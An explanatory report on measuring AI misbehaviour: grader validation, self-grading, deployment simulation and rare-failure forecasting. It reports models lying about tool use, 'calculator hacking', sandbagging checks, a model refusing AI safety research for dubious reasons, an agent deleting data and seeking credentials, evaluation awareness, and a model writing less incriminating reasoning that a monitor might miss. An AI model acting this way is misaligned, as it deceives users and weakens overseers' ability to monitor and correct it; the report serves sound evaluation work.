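Across the 15 models, self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. Self-ratings were less reliable for the repaired trivia models, whose harm fell by 39% while their self-ratings improved by 77%. The full-sized model had largely recovered, with a harm score of 0.18, but the two smaller ones had not. A developer who checked a repair by asking the model whether it was harmless would have been too optimistic.

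It is also unclear what the self-ratings measure. A model that has learned to produce ugly statements may produce them about itself too, so its rating would be another effect of the damage rather than an assessment of it. One test is to have the damaged model rate AI systems in general and see whether it rates them all badly. The harm scores have a weakness too, because GPT-4.1 graded every reply, including those from the largest versions, which were derived from GPT-4.1 itself.

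The two studies' findings can both be right. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed enormously in overall character, whereas Blandfort and Pawar examined the situations in which a given model behaves worse. The companion chatbot's developer needs the second kind of test because it is looking for rare bad advice from an otherwise friendly model.

Training models to predict their own behaviour better hasn't solved the problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, and the models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

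Some recent models produce warnings about their own testimony. With each release, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card describing the tests it ran. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model often produces statements that it can't introspect reliably. Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5 unusually sceptical of its self-reports. These remarks are self-reports too, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of a model's self-reports with its measured behaviour.

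### How to validate a grader

For the companion chatbot, the grader's instructions might define the behaviour as "advises the user to avoid contact with a friend or relative", give some borderline examples, and require the grader to quote the sentence it based the label on. People have to settle the definition first, because careful readers could disagree about whether it covers cases such as the chatbot recommending a quiet night in after a user mentions a party.

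To validate the grader, people label a sample of the same conversations without seeing its labels. The developer needs to compare the two sets of labels to find the grader's recall, which is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Overall agreement can be high even when the grader is useless. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains the bad advice, a grader that never flags anything will agree with people 99.99% of the time.

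Measuring recall is hard when the behaviour is rare, because 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would contain about one real case. Developers can get around this by adding known bad cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes such a test of a Claude supervisor model, which checks part of Claude's coding work inside the company for misbehaviour. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial records containing subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98% of another 46. It also caught all five real records that staff had edited to include an attack.

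The 187 artificial cases are useful evidence, though real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than misbehaviour written for a test. The five edited records add little evidence, since a supervisor with a recall of 55% would catch all five about once in 20 attempts. The test also did not cover the next step, in which another Claude model removes common false alarms from roughly 10,000 warnings a week. If that filter discarded, to take an invented figure, one real case in five, overall recall would fall from 91% to 73%.

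### What a 30% miss rate does to an estimate

Suppose 100 of the companion chatbot's 1,000,000 daily conversations contain the bad advice, and the grader misses 30% of them. All figures in this example are invented.

| | No false alarms | 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0 | 1,000 |
| Apparent prevalence | 0.7 in 10,000 | 10.7 in 10,000 |
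| True prevalence | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Without false alarms, the estimate is 30% too low. A correct forecast that the rate will reach at least 1 in 10,000 could then be scored as wrong, because a true rate of 1.2 in 10,000 would appear as 0.84 in 10,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the estimate is more than ten times too high, because there are so many harmless conversations to mislabel.

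If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the second column this gives (0.00107 − 0.001) ÷ (0.7 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags would imply about 2.4 in 10,000. A safer method is to have people read the 1,070 flagged conversations and confirm the 70 real cases. Dividing 70 by the recall of 0.7 then gives an estimate of 100 real cases in total.

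The recall figure is uncertain too. If it comes from a test in which the grader caught 35 of 50 known cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. With 70 confirmed cases, the true total could then be roughly 85 to 125 a day.

A change in the grader's miss rate is especially misleading. Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot, and it still gives the bad advice 100 times a day but phrases it so gently that the grader now misses 70% of cases instead of 30%. The number of flagged cases drops from 70 to 30, and the developer reports a 57% improvement although users get as much bad advice as before. The developer can avoid this error by measuring the grader's recall again for each new version, using examples of that version's bad replies.

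### Self-preference and shared errors

A model used as a grader may also favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to establish from ratings alone, because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. One solution is to keep the text the same and change only the name of its supposed author.

Anthropic included such an evaluation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of that card, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale when told that a transcript came from Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The label therefore seems to matter little for the two strongest models, except perhaps when a transcript is close to a pass mark.

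That result doesn't rule out shared blind spots. A grader that mistakes possessive replies for supportive ones will do so whoever the supposed author is, so it would show no self-preference even though each of those labels is wrong.

Agreement between graders is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each miss 30% of cases (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of cases (0.3³). If they learned the same blind spot from similar training, they will all miss the same 30%. The second group agrees more often, so it looks more reliable, but it finds fewer cases.

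Human review won't reveal shared misses if people read only what the grader flags. *Section 4b* describes a check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model reviewed 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview taking tests of dangerous capabilities and flagged 20 for people to read, one of which showed possible sandbagging. Reading the 20 shows how many were false alarms. To estimate how many cases the grader missed, people would have to read a sample of the other 980.

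A panel of judges from different developers is less likely to share one company's blind spots. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the replies of eleven models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. The judges were not told which model had written each reply. The researchers combined the three harm scores, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with a formula that gives more weight to the most severe judge:

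combined score = 0.2 × ln[(e^(x₁/0.2) + e^(x₂/0.2) + e^(x₃/0.2)) ÷ 3]

If two judges give a reply 0.1 and the third gives it 0.9, the combined score is 0.69, while the plain average is 0.37. A single judge's warning can therefore keep the combined score high, even if it is a false alarm. No way of combining the scores can catch a harm that all three judges miss.

Two of the judges were also among the eleven models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was rated the least harmful. It may have deserved that place, but a reader can't tell how much its own ratings contributed. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the choice of judges. Recalculating each model's score without the judge from its own developer would show how much that judge affected it.

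### Claude working on Claude's tests

Evaluation also depends on software that sends the prompts, records the replies and adds up the scores. A mistake in this software can change a result even if every label is correct. For example, a script that counts missing replies as harmless will lower the apparent rate of harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that the company, under time pressure, used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. The company also used its own models to make the ratings for an index, published in September 2026, of how much of its AI research Claude leads.

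Anthropic says it trusts Claude models to conduct and score evaluations of Opus 4.6 mainly because staff spent dozens of hours reviewing the evaluators' outputs. It also argues that Claude Opus 4.5, which did much of this work along with earlier models, was unlikely to have subtly sabotaged the tests because it had consistently behaved as expected in real use. Anthropic reports that when it tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, the model was poor at doing so subtly.

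Critics find this insufficient. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi relays forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 had debugged its own evaluation infrastructure and that Claude models did so much of the evaluation. In a second post on the model, thezvi asks how anyone can trust an evaluation if Claude always evaluates Claude.

Opus 4.5's good record is reasonable evidence against sabotage, although part of that record comes from monitoring by Claude models. It is much weaker evidence against honest mistakes. Even a well-behaved model can misjudge the same replies that its successor does, or introduce a bug that nobody notices. Dozens of hours of human review could reveal such errors, but how reassuring that is depends on which outputs people read and how many errors they found.

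The critics' "always" goes too far, since outsiders also test Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found that Opus 4.5 would sometimes refuse to take part in AI safety research for dubious reasons, a problem Anthropic had missed. Anthropic learned of it before release and later judged such refusals rare in ordinary use. Still, the company ran most evaluations of Opus 5 in-house.

### Checks for anyone reading an assessment

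When an assessment includes a model's statement about its own behaviour, readers should check whether the model was also asked the same question about a generic system. Suppose the companion chatbot answers "almost never" about itself and "in 5% of conversations" about chatbots in general (invented figures). The gap may only reflect the model's bias towards flattering itself. If the two answers are the same, the developer has probably learned what the model predicts for chatbots in general, which the developer could have learned by asking a rival's model.

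The assessment should also name the graders and the companies that made them. Blandfort and Pawar had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grade most of the open-ended replies and GPT-5.4 nano grade Gemini's, so that no model graded its own replies. They didn't need a grader for the airline's rules, because software could detect a forbidden change to a booking. Graders from different developers may still make the same errors, since they are trained on much of the same text, so the conversations on which they disagree are good ones for people to read.

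The number of real cases of bad advice in the human-labelled sample matters more than the number of conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains bad advice, a random sample of 5,000 probably contains none. The sample should include known cases and some conversations that the grader passed, and the assessment should give the recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

Finally, a reader can ask who wrote and repaired the test software. Ideally, neither the candidate model nor a closely related model was involved. If the developer did use the candidate model, another team should review the changes and run the software on chatbots whose behaviour it already knows. A chatbot built to give the bad advice in every reply should score 100%. If it scores 70%, the team has found a fault in the software before relying on the candidate's result.

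## Replaying real conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave

A grader can only label replies a model has already written, so the developer also has to decide what the model will reply to. The developer of the companion chatbot could write test prompts about loneliness, or replay conversations from its previous chatbot and have the candidate model write new replies. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the second method, which it calls deployment simulation.

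### The five steps

Suppose a user told the old chatbot about a bad week, exchanged six messages with it and then wrote that a friend had invited her to dinner. The developer keeps the conversation up to and including that message, deletes the old chatbot's answer and has the candidate model write a new one, which the user never sees. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to the chosen message.
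2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

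The developer freezes the graders because a change in their instructions could look like a change in the model. But if a frozen grader misses the same share of cases in the forecast and the later measurement, the two can agree while both are too low. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies from GPT-5 and its successors, a form of self-grading, although it had validated these graders for earlier reports.

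OpenAI's rates are per reply, but the companion chatbot's forecast is per conversation, so the developer has to convert the replay's rate before comparing it with the forecast. For example, if each reply had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the bad advice and a typical conversation had ten replies (invented figures), about 1 in 10,000 conversations would contain it.

### Weaknesses of ordinary tests

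Tests that people write in advance cover only the failures they thought of. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and few people would think to test for it. When researchers later audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, they found the habit, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release by running the same audit. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, identified in hindsight.

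Ordinary tests also use unrepresentative prompts. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7% of the challenging prompts on that subject, but in only about 0.11% of its replies in actual use. The prompts can show whether a model still fails in hard cases, but its failure rate on them is a poor estimate of how often users will encounter a failure.

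The third weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. A companion chatbot that recognised a test might recommend the dinner during the test but discourage it after release.

Replaying a random sample of real conversations helps with all three problems. The developer doesn't have to imagine the situations, which occur in realistic proportions and in real users' words. Replaying more conversations also widens the coverage, and this takes computing power but little extra human work.

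### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

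Knowing whether each behaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the disallowed-content categories, so their predictions can be compared with the simulation's there. In these categories, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, with the same threshold, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

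For example, the rate of replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulated rate also fell, from 26.1 to 14.3, but the failure rate on challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

The gap between the simulation's 92% and the challenging prompts' 54% depends partly on one category, extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts didn't predict a direction of change in three of the 13 cases, and the researchers counted all three as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With extremism and the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation did better in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

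### Multiplicative error

A forecast of the rate itself is harder to get right. The researchers measured the accuracy of these forecasts by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(predicted ÷ observed, observed ÷ predicted)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, so the error was 35.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 21. The error would have been the same if the two rates were swapped, although that mistake would have led to too much caution rather than too little.

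The formula doesn't work if a rate is zero, so the researchers add half a case to each count and one to the number of replies. Zero cases in 200,000 replies then counts as a rate of about 0.25 per 100,000.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method distinguished common behaviours from rare ones well. That is easier than predicting how a rate will change, because many behaviours stay common or rare from one model to the next.

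The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if we assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
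| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, which is impressive. For the last three behaviours, it predicted a decrease but the rates increased, so OpenAI would have done better to assume no change.

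A developer should also look at the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates. The forecast for calculator hacking had a multiplicative error eight times as large as the one for fabricated facts, but it was too low by only 33.5 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with 195 for fabricated facts.

Emotional reliance, which includes encouraging users to depend exclusively on the assistant, is the category closest to the companion chatbot's bad advice. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 cases per 100,000 (an invented figure), GPT-5.4 would have stayed under it in the simulation but exceeded it in actual use.

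### No overall gain over assuming that nothing changes

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a press summary, reports the 92% figure but not this result.

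The test used a score based on how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. For a predicted rate p and k cases in n replies, the score is

loss = −[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ n

and a lower loss is better. Common behaviours tend to affect this score most. The simulation gained almost as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. A comparison that depends so heavily on three categories could easily come out differently for the next model.

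OpenAI emphasises the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of those 11 categories and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer can't restrict its forecast to them because it doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

The simulation predicted rates more accurately than challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). That comparison was not very demanding, because the researchers converted scores on challenging prompts into expected rates by fitting a line to the results of just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

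The revised forecasts for GPT-5.4 also date from after its release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protected the new forecasts from hindsight, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their method look worse. Their openness about this makes the published figures more credible.

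OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 already include such estimates, with rates of disallowed content estimated on a sample resembling real traffic.

### Separating a poor simulation from a change in users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after release separated these causes. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any difference from the observed rate had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing this replay with the original replay, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of the change in conversations.

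Here is how that would work for the companion chatbot, with invented rates per 100,000 replies.

| Comparison | Rates | Error | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model replayed on old conversations, and on its own | 4 and 6 | 1.5 | Different conversations |
| New model replayed on its own conversations, and in real use | 6 and 12 | 2 | Unfaithful environment |
| New model replayed on old conversations, and in real use | 4 and 12 | 3 | Both |

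Here both errors make the forecast too low, so they multiply, but errors can also cancel. If the rate in real use had been 4, the forecast would have been correct even though each part was off by a factor of 1.5. A single accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software generating replies differed from the software in the real product, and they say they have since fixed it. OpenAI can fix this kind of error more easily than one caused by what users talk about, which it can't control. Confirming the fix would require comparing another round of forecasts with outcomes.

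The study also covers only a few months and closely related models, so we can learn little from it about larger changes in how people use a product. Even during one model's deployment, rates varied from week to week, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the product may explain some of this variation. The researchers concluded that using only the most recent conversations would probably have been better. For the companion chatbot, however, recent conversations can leave out seasonal topics, since a sample from September contains no conversations about spending Christmas alone.

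### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers first had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's work and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of ordinary evaluations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for real ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a specific solution file often made the evaluations recognizable. The real conversations misclassified as tests mostly came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

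This shows that the replayed conversations look real, but it doesn't show what the model was thinking when it replied. The researchers therefore also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model explicitly stated that it was undergoing an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment evaluations. Metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of samples from ordinary evaluations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

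A model could still recognise a test without writing that it has done so. But a replayed chat contains few clues that it is a test, because the user's words are real and only the final reply is new. It is harder to make a replay this realistic when the model also uses tools.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An AI agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other services hundreds of times during one task. The developer can't restore every file and website to its earlier state. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might delete data or leak a password, the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

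OpenAI's solution was to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate tries to open a file, the tool simulator writes what the computer would have returned. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that identical requests get identical results;
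- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past tool requests and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated run of the same task to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

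The discriminator and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may represent realistic output in similar ways, and a stronger or unrelated judge might detect more signs of simulation. A second check partly addresses this concern. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 and simulated tools, the model misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use.

OpenAI later used the method on a much more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Minor misbehaviour also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

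The simulation was less convincing this time. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra may therefore have behaved better in the replay than it would in real work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

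Some of the drop in flags could come from reasoning that is harder to read rather than less misbehaviour. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. Monitoring what Astra does in real coding tasks, with checks that don't rely on its reasoning, would be better evidence.

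### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside assessors usually can't see a company's conversations, so the researchers repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to let their chats be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models.

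Predictions made by replaying WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old. An assessor could use such a replay to learn that a behaviour occurs in roughly 1 in 10,000 replies rather than 1 in 100, but not to check whether a developer has met a precise limit.

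*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where WildChat fails. The error was below about 11 for 95% of the predictions, but much larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Regular users of a companion chatbot probably write much more, so an assessor would want a collection with longer personal conversations.

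Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, removing it raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader given only a confident answer can't detect the doubts expressed in the chain of thought.

A public collection also lets assessors compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, had also tested 11 of these models, and its ranking of them was nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring.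 However, Petri tests for rarer and more serious misbehaviour, so both methods may partly be measuring a model's general quality.

### Inventing the customers as well

A company with a new product may have no suitable conversations to replay. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with invented customers. A language model plays a customer with a problem, such as a bank card that hasn't arrived, and responds to the agent. Simulated tools return invented account details. If a new version of the agent meets criteria set in advance, Nubank tries it on some real customers.

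To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each of four versions of the agent. An automated judge scored how often each version failed. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74, but this is weak evidence because, with only four versions, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulation also predicted the level of failure poorly. The worst version's failure score was 0.56 in simulation and 0.44 in real use.

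The simulated customers wrote more than real ones, typically 111 words over six messages compared with 19 words over three. Experts correctly identified 84% of real conversations as real and 70% of simulated ones as simulated. A simpler simulator, which relied on direct instructions to a language model, ranked the best version of the agent worst. The simulator's design can therefore change how versions rank, and a developer who didn't compare simulated conversations with real ones might not notice that a ranking was wrong.

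In Nubank's later trials with customers, a new agent that the team had refined with simulations raised by 4.9 percentage points the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for human support. Satisfaction also rose. The comparison was with an older agent that handled fewer kinds of request, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the simulations. Alcobaça and colleagues also report no customer trials of the versions that the simulation rejected, some of which might have done well.

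Replay is better for estimating how often something will happen, because real people wrote the messages. Invented users are more useful for testing a new feature or seeing how a long conversation develops. But a language model playing a lonely user might explain her feelings in full paragraphs, when a real user would only type "staying in tonight". The companion chatbot's developer should check whether the chatbot also gives the bad advice in response to such short messages.

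### What a replay leaves out

A forecast based on replayed conversations is valid only if people use the new product in much the same way as the old one. For example, if a new companion chatbot can speak aloud or send the first message, a replay of typed chats that users started will include no examples of either.

A replay can also miss some current users. OpenAI's study excluded people who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects that worry them most, so a developer who made the same exclusions when testing a companion chatbot could underestimate how often it gives bad advice. Because of the sample size, OpenAI also doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

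Users may also change over time in response to the new model, but each replay adds only one new reply to a conversation the old model helped to shape. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though a friendship with a chatbot develops over months. If the new chatbot is warmer, a user might come back every night, tell it more and begin to ask whether she needs her friends. The old records would contain few such conversations, so the bad advice could become more common after release even if the forecast was accurate for the first week.

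A replay also can't measure effects outside the conversation. The user who mentioned the dinner invitation had already gone or stayed home before the replay, so the records can't show whether she would have listened to the new model.

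## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose that, after retraining the companion chatbot, the developer replays 100,000 past conversations and finds no bad advice in the new replies. The true rate may still be above zero. If bad advice occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that N independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N. At any higher rate, the developer would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound on p.

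For 100,000 clean replays, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or 30 cases a day at 1,000,000 conversations a day. Lowering it to one case a day would take 3 million clean replays. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every case. If the grader catches only 70% (a hypothetical figure), the bound rises to about 43 cases a day.

OpenAI's deployment simulations have the same limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would contain no such failure about 90% of the time, yet the chatbot would produce one about every ten days. New kinds of failure are even harder to find, because an audit may miss a single odd reply. OpenAI assumed that its audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 real replies, it could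 therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

### Using near misses

A pass or fail on one reply doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, using the most likely next word at every step. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

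*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses such near misses to forecast failures that didn't occur in the test. It starts from the elicitation probability p, the share of a model's answers that show a given behaviour when the model answers the same query many times. For the companion chatbot, a query would be a conversation up to the user's latest message. The tail quantile Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches or exceeds.

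The researchers convert each p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so extending a line of scores never produces a probability above 1. They then assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample tends towards under fairly general conditions. In that tail, the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises:

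log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

By definition, a fraction 1/n of the scores lies above the tail quantile, so the quantile increases linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. They assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, partly by analogy with the way a language model's errors shrink with more training. Theory doesn't guarantee this, so the assumption has to be checked against data.

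A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in n. The invented example below uses natural logarithms. The developer measured the first two rows and extrapolated the rest.

| Query | p | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 5.18 | −1.65 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 3.89 | −1.36 |

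Each step reduces −log p by a quarter. Of 1,000,000 conversations a day, about ten would have at least a 2% chance of producing the bad advice, although no conversation in a test of 1,000 had a chance close to that.

Smaller chances matter too, because they add up. If 10,000 conversations a day each had a p of 0.0001 (again invented), the chance of at least one bad reply that day would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A developer who looked only for conversations that regularly go wrong would miss this risk.

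### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 requests meant to elicit harmful information. The researchers used small samples of these requests to forecast how likely the most effective request in a much larger sample was to elicit such information.

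When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all forecasts of the worst query, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

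The straight-line forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones. In forecasts of how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a set threshold, the log-normal fit was off by a factor of several thousand on average, and the straight line by a factor of about six.

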